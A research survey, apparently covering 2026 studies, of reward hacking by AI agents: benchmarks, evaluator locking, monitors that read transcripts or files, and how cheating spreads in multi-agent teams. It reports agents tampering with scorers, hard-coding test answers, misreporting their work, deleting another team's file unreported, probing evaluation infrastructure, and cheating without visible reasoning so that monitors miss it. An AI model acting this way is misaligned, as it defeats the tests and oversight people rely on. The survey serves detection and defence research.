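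Asking agents to reflect more did not reduce hacking either. In a smaller experiment, agents had to label every attempt as valid, invalid or unsure and were told never to keep one they had marked invalid. Among runs with at least one logged experiment, the hacking rate was 56.3% with this requirement and 55.6% without it.

HackBench, by contrast, reports that agents rarely hacked when explicitly told not to. Prasad and colleagues got a similar result in preliminary tests on PostTrainBench. Agents cheated in none of four runs under the original rules, but in four of five runs after the researchers removed the specific bans, such as the one on training on test data.

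*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested prohibitions on a larger scale, with 22 models and 23 cybersecurity challenges. In each challenge, the agent has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, but many solutions are on the internet. Without a warning, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs. The strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the rate to 8.5%. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's own infrastructure. Four models cheated more under a stricter prompt, but each had only 23 runs per prompt, so a small rise is weak evidence of a real effect.

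Bans probably worked so much better in these tests than in BaitBench mainly because violations were easier to recognise. An agent that opens a published solution or trains on test questions can tell that it is doing something on the forbidden list. In BaitBench, the validity rule left the agent to judge whether a method was a violation. Averaging a user's past values is a standard technique, and an agent would recognise it as a violation only if it realised that future users would be new.

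HackBench's tasks also come from collections that were not built around a tempting shortcut, so an agent has to find or invent a way to cheat, whereas in BaitBench the shortcut is obvious in the data and improves the score far more than honest work can. The definitions of hacking matter too, because BaitBench's judges could count accidental overfitting, which a ban cannot prevent if the agent doesn't notice it. These differences occur together, so it is not possible to say how much each contributes.

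A ban also covers only the shortcuts its author thought of. Efroni designed the prompts in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* to vary how much information agents get about the planted hack, in order to test whether a general warning prevents exploits it does not describe. For now, a specific ban seems well worth including, but it offers little protection against an unexpected shortcut. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) reports that agents sometimes break such instructions even while citing them in their reasoning.

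### Did the agents simply do as they were told?

An agent told only to raise a score has arguably done its job if it raises the score. BaitBench's basic instructions partly support this objection. They included the line "the goal is simple: get the lowest rmse" and prohibited editing the evaluator and using the test labels, but not looking up an entity's past targets. The sample log in the instructions even listed "try target mean by group" as an ordinary experiment, although the imaginary agent had discarded it after a poor result.

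The basic instructions also did not say that the solution had to work for new users. A shop that wants to predict next month's spending by its existing customers should use their past spending. For that purpose, an agent that learned the signal and looked up the offset would have built the best model available, yet its score would still drop on BaitBench's held-out data. The hacking rate under the basic instructions is therefore a poor measure of misalignment in this task, because it mostly measures how agents behave when a user leaves out an important requirement.

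The objection is less convincing for the coin-flip task. Hardly anyone would want a model that has memorised random labels, and an agent that understood the data could at least have reported that the labels were random. The validity rule explicitly mentioned entity overlap and duplication, which left agents little excuse, but they still hacked in 54.0% of the runs that included it. Apart from the accidental cases, these are failures of alignment, because the agents knew what the user wanted to avoid.

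ODCV-Bench tests the same objection differently. Each scenario states rules the agent must respect and comes in two versions. In one, the user says the agent must ensure a certain result, and in the other, the user only says the result would be desirable. If direct orders were to blame, the violations should mostly disappear in the milder version, but they did not. The models broke the rules in both versions of a scenario 109 times, only under the direct order 50 times, and only under the milder wording 30 times. Direct orders made violations somewhat more common, but in most of these cases the milder wording was enough to produce one.

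### Locking the files

Agents cannot tamper with an evaluator that they cannot reach, however they interpret their instructions. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured how well such protection worked and how much overhead it added on three small machine learning tasks. They looked for two kinds of cheating: changing the code that computes the score, and reading test data during training. They could block either, both or neither. To block tampering, they computed the score with a clean copy of the evaluator outside the agent's workspace.

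The first experiment used a scripted attacker that always tried both to read the test data and to change the score. It read the test data in every run when only the evaluator was locked, and it changed the score in every run when only the test data was blocked. Locking the evaluator and blocking the test data together stopped all of its attacks, in 120 runs for each of two models.

Ordinary agents, which were told to improve the score but not to cheat, changed the evaluator in half of their runs. The logs contain no reads of the test data, but they could miss reads by programs that the agent started separately. Locking the evaluator eliminated successful tampering but increased the median running time by about 25–31%, mainly because of additional checks. For a control agent that changed nothing, full protection added only about 2%.

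The 50% rate is weak evidence about current agents. The two models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, are small and several years old, and the study counted any edit to the evaluator as attempted tampering, whatever its purpose. The study used two versions of the agent in equal numbers, so a rate of exactly one half could mean that one version always edited the evaluator and the other never did. The results for locking are more useful because the protection does not depend on why a model tries to edit the evaluator.

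### Gray Swan's tracker

Some newer successors to the models in these studies cheat much less in a more recent test. The test is part of the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, and it measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The published rates cover 20 models and give the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates for several models that do not appear on the tracker's front page.

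| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan defines cheating broadly to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In Faisal's example, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

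The rates are less precise than they look. According to Faisal, Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. With one variant per scenario, a model would have 125 runs and its rate would be a multiple of 0.8%. Rates of 1.1% and 4.1% are not multiples of 0.8%, so some scenarios probably had several variants and the true number of runs is higher. The 95% interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. A single cheating run in 125 would give a rate of 0.8%, with an interval from almost zero to about 4.4%. The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models may therefore be partly luck, but the difference between any of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be explained by luck.

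### Why the rates do not share a scale

Grok 4.20's rate of 62.8% in ODCV-Bench and Gemini 3.8 Flash's identical rate in Gray Swan's test are barely comparable, because each is an average that depends on the scenarios tested. BaitBench's 57.1%, for example, is the mean of its rates on three tasks, 82.5%, 72.5% and 16.3%. Without the last, a coin-flip task, the same agent behavior would give a rate of 77.5%.

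*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a blog post by a researcher at Goodhart Labs, reports what it describes as tentative results from the researcher's unfinished benchmark, which also tempts agents with shortcuts. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, whereas Gray Swan measured 4.1% for both. Two tests can therefore disagree about whether models are equally honest, as well as about how honest they are.

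The rates for Anthropic's Opus models show what happens when someone combines the tests into one series:

| Model | Test | Rate | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | ODCV-Bench | 1.3% | Deliberately breaking a rule to reach a target |
| Opus 4.6 | BaitBench | 76.1% | Submitting a solution that fails without the planted shortcut |
| Opus 4.6 | PostTrainBench | 14% | Contaminating the training data with test questions |
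| Opus 4.7 | ODCV-Bench | 0.0% | Deliberately breaking a rule to reach a target |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 14.1% | Cheating on an ordinary task |
| Opus 5.5 | Gray Swan | 4.1% | Cheating on an ordinary task |
| Opus 5.5 | Goodhart Labs | About 30% | Taking a planted shortcut |

The change of test explains most of the swings in the table, where Anthropic's models appear to become much worse, then perfect, then worse again. Opus 4.6 alone has rates of 76.1% and 14%, because one test gave it an obvious shortcut in ordinary-looking data and the other required it to break an explicit rule to take the shortcut.

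Two tests that use the same scenarios can still calculate the cheating rate with different denominators. Kouremetis found cheating in 33.0% of all runs without a warning, but in 37.1% of the runs that passed. Both rates are valid, but the second is more useful for deciding how far to trust a success.

Comparisons within one test are more reliable than comparisons across tests. Li, Fung and colleagues ran older models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios as the newer ones. From the older model to the newer, the violation rate fell in five families and rose in four. Only two changes were too large to be explained by chance, and both were increases. The rate rose from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% for Grok 4.1 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. On Gray Swan's test, the rate fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. Newer models are therefore not reliably more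 honest, although some of the latest do much better than their predecessors on the same scenarios.

A lower rate on the same test may mean that the model has become more honest, that its developer trained it to avoid one familiar kind of trap, or that it recognises that it is in a test. peralice found evidence of the last in Fable 5.2. In one environment, the model cheated in 34% of runs, but this fell to 7% after the researcher added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

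## Finding reward hacking in the record of a run

A planted shortcut leaves a trace that the test's designer already knows, so it is fairly easy to count how many agents took it. In an ordinary research run, nobody knows whether a hack happened, what kind it was or where in the record to look. There are five main ways to find out:

| Method | Evidence it uses | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
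| Held-out tests | Results on data the agent never saw | Forbidden methods that produce a real gain |
| Check for edited files | Changes to the scoring code or the test data | Hacks inside the agent's own program |
| Model that reads the transcript | Reasoning, commands and outputs | Conflicts with files that the transcript does not show |
| Judge that can open files | Code, logs and data as well | Faults that leave no trace in any file |
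| Asking the agent | The agent's own account | Actions the agent considers acceptable |

### Three checks on the same programs

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared held-out tests, a check for edited files and a model judge on the same work. The team gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems. Each problem came in a folder with a file for the solution, a script that ran the tests, and most of the test cases with their correct answers. Instead of solving the problem, an agent could copy the answers into its program (hard-coding) or change the script. The team held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, without telling the agents. The judge saw the problem and the finished program but not the transcript. The three agents ran on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now old models.

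A program that passes the visible tests but fails a held-out one is suspicious, and 14 programs did this. Human review found that seven were hacks, three were rough methods that worked on many inputs without solving the problem, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or overlooked an unusual case. Another seven hacks did not show this pattern, because four passed every test and three failed even the visible ones.

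The check for edited files found one hack. Gemini changed the test script and removed its time limit, although the program it had written was correct. The other alarms came from runs in which Gemini deleted the script after passing all the tests, probably to tidy up. The remaining hacks were all hard-coded answers, which this check cannot detect because they are in the agent's own program.

GPT-5 was the most useful of the three checks. Of the 308 programs from the other two agents, 12 were hacks. GPT-5 missed two of these and wrongly flagged three other programs. Both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test case, which GPT-5 could not see. Apart from some spot checks, people reviewed only the programs that at least one method had flagged, so these numbers would not include hacks that all three methods missed.

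Contest problems are also easy for a judge, as Gabor and colleagues acknowledge, because the programs are short and it is usually clear what a correct answer is.

### False alarms and honest failures

For comparison, Gabor and colleagues cite METR's tests of GPT-5 on longer and more complex tasks. METR's judge missed the same share of hacks, one in six, but wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs instead of 1%. Because honest runs are far more common than hacks, even a 4.6% error rate can make most flags wrong. METR found 18 hacks in 789 runs. If the error rates apply to those runs, the judge caught 15 hacks and raised about 35 false alarms, so about 70% of its flags were wrong.

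Failed runs are especially likely to cause false alarms because honest mistakes can also inflate a score. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a small office task to test whether monitors, models that read a trajectory to look for misconduct, can tell such mistakes from reward hacking. The agent has to match orders with delivery records, and its visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. If there are six orders, one agent might work on all six, get three wrong and mark all six complete. Another might handle three correctly and remove the other three from its list. Both would get a perfect score after handling only three orders correctly.

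Kezendirane separated such cases by undoing the suspected trick and recalculating the score. With the three missing orders back on the list, the second agent's score falls to 50%. The first agent's score stays perfect because there is no trick to undo.

The monitors had to manage without this calculation. They judged 60 runs by an agent using a small Llama model, including 14 with an attempted hack and 35 honest failures:

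| Monitor | Hacks caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to look for two specific tricks | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to look for anything that inflates the score | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, told to look for anything that inflates the score | 9 | 1 |
| A program with two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |

Changing the prompt only shifted the small model from raising too many false alarms to missing too many hacks. Gemini, a more capable model, raised few false alarms and still caught most of the hacks. The fixed rules beat every model, but Kezendirane had written them for exactly these two tricks. In 30 further runs with a trick that neither the rules nor the prompts named, Gemini usually described the agent's actions correctly but never flagged them. This was a small study with weak agents, but it suggests that simple rules are the best check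 for known hacks and that a model monitor is needed mainly for unknown ones, the kind Gemini failed to recognise.

Monitors seem to detect reward hacking better when they can compare runs. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) tested models on 517 runs from coding tasks. The best model, GPT-5.2, had a detection rate of 63% when it judged runs in groups and 45% when it judged them one at a time. The proportion of clean runs in a group also substantially affected the detection rate, so a rate from a test with many hacks may not apply where hacks are rare.

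### HackBench: one command in 264

The record of a research run is much longer than a contest program. Li and colleagues drew up their eight categories of hack for HackBench, which tests whether a monitor can find the exact commands that make up a hack. Its 169 trajectories come from agents running GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 on 13 machine learning tasks. The median trajectory has more than a million characters and 264 commands, and the median number of hacking commands is one.

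A monitor also has to understand the task. In one task, the agent trains a model to predict the next frames in a video of moving digits. Most of each frame is black, so a model that predicts almost pure black can score better than one that draws the digits slightly out of place. One agent saved a model called "ZeroPredictor". Saving a model is an ordinary step, so a monitor would miss the problem unless it understood why this model scored well.

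Li and colleagues score monitors by precision, recall and F1. Suppose a run contains two hacking commands, and a monitor flags four commands, including both hacks:

- Precision is the share of flagged commands that are hacks: 2/4, or 50%.
- Recall is the share of hacks that the monitor flagged: 2/2, or 100%.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall): 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 67%.

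A monitor that flags one of two hacking commands and nothing else has 100% precision, 50% recall and an F1 score of about 67%. A monitor that flags both, along with two harmless commands, has 50% precision, 100% recall and the same F1. The F1 score alone therefore doesn't show whether a monitor wastes reviewers' time or misses hacks.

| Monitor | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.9% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
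| Muse Wonder | 61.5% | 67.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.0% | 54.8% | 68.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 52.7% | 56.6% | 54.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.5% | 58.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.9% | 55.2% | 57.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.0% | 44.7% | 38.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 32.3% | 37.4% | 33.0% |

Each number is an average over the 169 trajectories. Opus 5's average F1 is lower than the 71% calculated from its average precision and recall, because precision and recall were far apart in some trajectories.

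A monitor that flags the wrong command in a hacked run scores zero, even though in practice it would still have sent a reviewer to a run that deserved attention. In that respect, the test is harder than ordinary monitoring, and these scores don't show what share of hacked runs a monitor would catch.

The task is easier in another respect, because every trajectory in HackBench contains a hack and a monitor that flags every run is not penalized. The instructions let the monitor return an empty list if a run is legitimate, but here that answer is always wrong. The results therefore don't measure how often a monitor would flag honest runs, and METR's numbers show how much this false positive rate matters when hacks are rare.

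### Do inserted hacks resemble real ones?

Only 41 of the trajectories contain hacks that the agents committed themselves. GLM-5.2 made the other 128 by inserting hacking commands into real runs and changing any later outputs that those commands would have affected. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 then checked whether each insertion was a hack and was consistent with the rest of the record, and people settled the cases where the two models disagreed.

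This method provides many kinds of hack at known positions, surrounded by real research. But the agent's later commands stay the same after a hack is inserted, whereas an agent that had just inflated its score might have stopped looking for improvements. Inserted hacks could be easier to find because they don't fit the agent's plan, or harder because nothing in its earlier reasoning leads up to them. They may also resemble each other, since one model wrote them all. Li and colleagues report a single set of scores for all 169 trajectories, so it is unclear whether the monitors did better on inserted hacks or natural ones.

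Kezendirane cites research which found that monitors trained on hacks that models had produced on request often failed to recognise hacks that arose during reinforcement learning. This is some reason for caution, but it applies only indirectly to the monitors in HackBench, which had no such training.

The natural hacks may not be typical either. GPT-5.6 Sol searched the transcripts for candidates, and people then audited what it found. Any hack it overlooked is missing from the benchmark, so the natural hacks are probably easier for models to find than the average real hack.

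### A judge that opens the files

Even a complete transcript may not be enough to check an agent's report. A monitor has to examine the code to notice that the report describes a method the code does not carry out. For their study of 45 failure patterns, Fei and colleagues therefore used an AI judge that could open each run's files and run code. The judge had to cover every stage of the research and support each failure it reported with checkable evidence, such as a line number or an exact value. A separate program rejected analyses that were too thin, and the judge had to redo them.

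One task on quantum error correction required the agent to search for the setting that gives the fewest errors. The agent's program contained a real search, but by default it skipped this search and wrote out a stored answer. The agent explained this in the code's comments, but a reader could not tell from the answer alone.

To validate the judge, Fei and colleagues compared its labels with those of three human experts on 50 trajectories. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

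κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters here because a typical pattern is absent from most runs, so two people who label at random will often agree that it is absent. If each marks it as present in 20% of runs, they will agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 68%, of the runs. The judge agreed with the experts on 92.1% of the individual labels, which gives a kappa of (0.921 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.75, the value Fei and colleagues report.

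| Method | Agreement on patterns | Recall on patterns | Kappa by pattern | Kappa by underlying cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, one reading of the transcript | 84.6% | 63.5% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Judge with access to the files | 92.1% | 80.7% | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The experts' agreement with each other reached a kappa of 0.85 after five rounds of refining the definitions. The judge's agreement was therefore closer to the experts' level than to that of the single reading.

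Access to the files probably explains much of the improvement, since the largest gain was in recall. But the judge also had a detailed procedure and had to redo weak analyses, and the study did not test these separately. The experts refined their definitions on the same 50 runs, so agreement could be lower on new runs. Most of the 45 patterns are weaknesses, such as unsupported conclusions, rather than cheating, so a kappa of 0.75 does not show how many reward hacks the judge would find.

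### Reading the agent's reasoning

Agents often write down their reasoning as they work, which can make it much easier for a monitor to catch reward hacking. In *Terminal Wrench* (2026), GPT-5.4 gave suspicion scores to hacked runs of command-line tasks and to 2,352 legitimate runs. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of the legitimate runs, it caught 82% of the hacks when it had the full record, but only 44% when it saw just the agent's actions and their outputs.

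This loss looks much smaller in the AUC, a common summary measure, which fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen hack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen legitimate run. A monitor with an AUC above 0.9 can therefore miss more than half of the hacks at a realistic threshold.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found in July 2026 that a model's reasoning is not always available to read. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers five models on cybersecurity tasks, in which a model must find a hidden string by breaking into a simulated system. AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside the scope of the task or broke an explicit rule, whether or not it meant to deceive anyone. An AI monitor read the record of each run and labelled both the individual actions and the run as a whole.

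All five models tried to cheat, although nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The margin of error for GPT-5.4 is about three percentage points, so its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could be due to chance. AISI treats all the rates as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases. AISI checked the monitor against cheating that people had already found, but this cannot reveal kinds of cheating that both people and the monitor miss.

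According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of the cases where it cheated. The model decides how much reasoning to write for each action. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which is a practical limit for any outside tester. But in several cases, the reasoning showed a model considering whether an action would be cheating and then going ahead with it.

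Ordinary computer security can also expose misconduct. A configuration mistake had made one of AISI's tasks impossible, and the model kept trying to cheat. It eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which triggered a security alert. AISI reports no damage, but says the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure system.

In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

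### Asking the agent

The easiest check is to ask the agent whether it did anything suspicious or forbidden. In AISI's experiments, the models did not consistently acknowledge their cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Even when they admitted an action, they often said the rules allowed it. AISI thinks some of these answers may reflect misunderstanding rather than dishonesty.

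Models judged themselves much more harshly in ODCV-Bench, which gave them a scoring guide for their own finished runs. Asking about a specific rule may therefore get a more useful answer than asking generally about suspicious behaviour, although neither study compared the two. A run is worth examining if the model admits to misbehaving, but a denial is weak evidence that it did nothing wrong.

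## How cheating and neglect spread in teams of agents

Developers increasingly give research to teams of agents that share messages and results. A single agent usually follows one line of work at a time, while a team can test several ideas in parallel and warn its members about dead ends. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) had a team improve a small language model, much as in Karpathy's autoresearch. The agents criticised each other's proposals before running them and logged every result, including failures. The team reached a given loss after 34 experiments, while a single agent needed 65 to reach the same loss.

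Sharing can also spread a bad result. These agents all build on the current best program, so if that program exploits the scoring, later experiments inherit the exploit. The system reruns experiments that show small gains with a second random seed, which filters out some lucky results but not an exploit that works with every seed. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, describes two discovery systems in which stored findings steer later experiments. Neither system was tested to see whether it can recover when a stored finding is wrong.

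Tests of single agents can miss these problems because a model's behaviour depends on what it has just read, which in a team includes other agents' code and approvals. Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents gave their code branch the same name. If one copy takes a shortcut, many others may too.

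### The swarm experiments

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether agents cheat because they have seen a teammate cheat. Vaid preregistered all of them, recording the design and predictions before running each one.

Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong answer in its visible tests, so no correct program could pass them all. Agents were not allowed to write code for particular test inputs, and had to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to make the faulty test pass. Agents in teams had a shared file showing what their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check usually labelled each program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise, so it accepted cheats and rejected correct work.

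The study covers six commercial models and 20,111 agents, but an agent counts again in every round, and about 80% of the total ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. The main results for that model are:

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated | Did Vaid control who saw it? |
|---|---|---|
| An empty record, in a team's first round | 33% | No comparison group in this experiment |
| A live teammate's accepted cheat / only honest work | 94% / 4% | Apparently not |
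| One planted accepted cheat / none | 96% / 44% | Yes |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% | No comparison group |
| A new problem, after an accepted cheat / after an empty record | 70% / 32% | Yes |
| At least one cheating neighbour in a network / none | 44% / 2% | No |

The difference between the 33% cheating rate in teams and the 7% rate among agents working alone may not be an effect of teamwork, because the team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. This sentence seems to have been enough to start the cheating. Single agents who received it cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents who had an empty record and did not receive it.

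The gap between 94% and 4% probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because a problem that tempts one agent in a live team probably tempts its teammates too, whether or not they read the record. The planted cheats avoid this problem because Vaid decided which agents saw them. One accepted cheat still raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

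Every worker in that experiment saw a rejected example, so it is unclear how many of the 34% cheated because of it. With an empty record, the same model's cheating rate ranged from zero to 44%, depending on the instructions. A controlled comparison gives better evidence that rejection helps. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the rate from 96% to 68%, though most agents still copied the cheat.

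The result on new problems is causal but narrow. Both problems were in the same conversation, and most of the exposed agents had presumably cheated on the first one, so they may have been repeating their own behavior. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, and each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were honest. None of the work had an "accepted" label. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds on the first problem, but no agent cheated on the second.

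An agent's exposure in these networks depended on how its neighbours had behaved, so the 44% and 2% are not a controlled comparison. Other things also influenced the agents. In a separate test, seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from zero to 14%. Vaid did control whether the honest agents posted warnings, and the warnings kept cheating at 12% instead of 30%. Each of these two rates comes from 764 agents, but with 191 unplanted agents per network, that is only four networks in each group.

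Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. In small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was labeled "accepted". A team should therefore check work on hidden tests before it marks anything as accepted.

### Which models copy, and when a hack spreads

Not every Claude model shares Opus 5.5's clean record. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) showed models three programs written by a small agent that had learned to hack its tests. Opus 4.7 then submitted a hack in 52% of its attempts and GPT-5.5 in 0.8%. When GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it could try again, it hacked in 14.5% of cases, which a test of first attempts alone would not have shown.

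Hu and colleagues also derived a condition for a rare hack to become more common. Suppose each agent sees k programs that passed the tests. Let θ be the chance that it submits a hack when exactly one of them is a hack, and u the chance that it passes honestly when none is. If a small share x of passing programs are hacks, an agent sees one with probability of about kx, so it produces a new hack with probability kxθ. Honest passes occur at a rate of about u. The new share of hacks is therefore roughly kxθ/u, and the growth factor is:

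R = kθ / u

Hacks spread if R is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. With k = 5 and θ = 10%, R is 0.6 on an easy task where agents succeed honestly 80% of the time, and 2.5 on a hard task where they succeed honestly 20% of the time. Honest successes dilute the hacks, so hacks are most likely to spread on hard problems, which include most worthwhile research.

### When nobody takes responsibility

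Teams can also do harm through neglect. In social psychology, diffusion of responsibility is people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in Claude models. They had either one agent or a team of agents, made up of a manager and eight programmers, build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

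The program could not do both, because the test had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients and it had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged everyone else at $500, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money, and teams chose money more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. It was 36 points lower with Opus 4.7 and about one point lower with Sonnet 4.6.

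On a second task, where getting views for a news site conflicted with avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. Neither a model's general ability nor its result on one task predicted how its teams would behave on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete sepsis program, noticed harm or tried to fix it. Teams running Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents. Across the models, accounting for these behaviours shrank the single agents' advantage from 24 points to 4. This supports diffusion of responsibility as an explanation but does not prove it, because the study did not assign the behaviours at random. The model reading the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels even though it had to quote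 evidence. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a programmer responsible for the whole system who could change any file. The lead alone often helped, and the specification alone helped modestly. Peer review did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

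Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a failed review in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. An agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the proposal without comment. The study found large gaps between teams and single agents for some Claude models but few for GPT models, so this kind of neglect is not universal.

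### Agents that share a budget

Each researcher in a company or laboratory may have their own agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated 4 to 16 researchers who shared an overnight budget for model use that was too small for all their jobs. Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible value when one agent served everyone, but 30% when each researcher had a separate agent and the agents could message each other.

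The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. By contrast, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other researchers' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, but Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so a group score alone would make the behaviour look good.

Teams also did worse than a single agent at merging code, scheduling patients and arranging group orders or bookings, although the size of the gap varied by model. A team lead told to rank jobs by value solved the budget problem for groups of four and eight, but a lead in charge of checkout made almost no difference to orders and bookings. In those tasks, agents often checked out before reading their messages. Blocking checkout until agents had read their messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, while simply retrying fixed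 46%.

### Puzzles, simulated offices and real laboratories

An honest agent could never pass Vaid's puzzles, but a research agent can usually make some honest progress or report a partial result, so the puzzles may exaggerate how often agents cheat. The "accepted" label is more realistic, because any loop that keeps whatever raises the score gives its agents a similar signal. In alignment research, so does a model judge that a team of agents has learned to game.

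The simulated offices are further from research. Their designers made the goals conflict, so the results mostly measure how teams handle trade-offs and scarce resources. The scenario with a shared compute budget is the closest to research, but its agents only scheduled jobs and did not have to judge whether any finding was true.

Evidence from a working laboratory is more encouraging. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi et al., 2026), a team of Claude agents ran X-ray experiments with one scientist. In 59–68% of error corrections, at least two participants were involved in making, catching or fixing the error. In one case, the lead agent confirmed that the minimum distance between measurements was set to 0.01 mm. The scientist noticed on a plot that the points were still 0.05 mm apart, and another agent fixed the code.

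Teams can therefore catch mistakes as well as spread them. But an audit of corrections covers only the errors that someone caught, and the study did not compare the team with a single agent. These were also honest mistakes, which a teammate has little reason to copy.

### Imitation, permission or diffusion of responsibility

An agent might cheat after a teammate does because it has learned a method that works, or because it now believes the rules allow it. Vaid found evidence for both. Showing single agents a working cheat without saying who wrote it raised cheating from 4 to 12 of 60, and most agents copied even a rejected cheat, which suggests imitation. But changing only the label on the same code also changed the rate of cheating, and the sentence about acceptance led agents to cheat when there was nothing to copy. These two results suggest that the agents' beliefs about what is allowed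 had changed.

The line about the audit is harder to interpret because agents also learned from it that the cheater had been penalised. They may have wanted to avoid a penalty without changing their view of the rules. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) found that penalties can also reduce compliance among AI purchasing assistants. Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed a strictly worded environmental rule, but its compliance fell to 34% when the instructions mentioned a small fine that was unlikely to be enforced.

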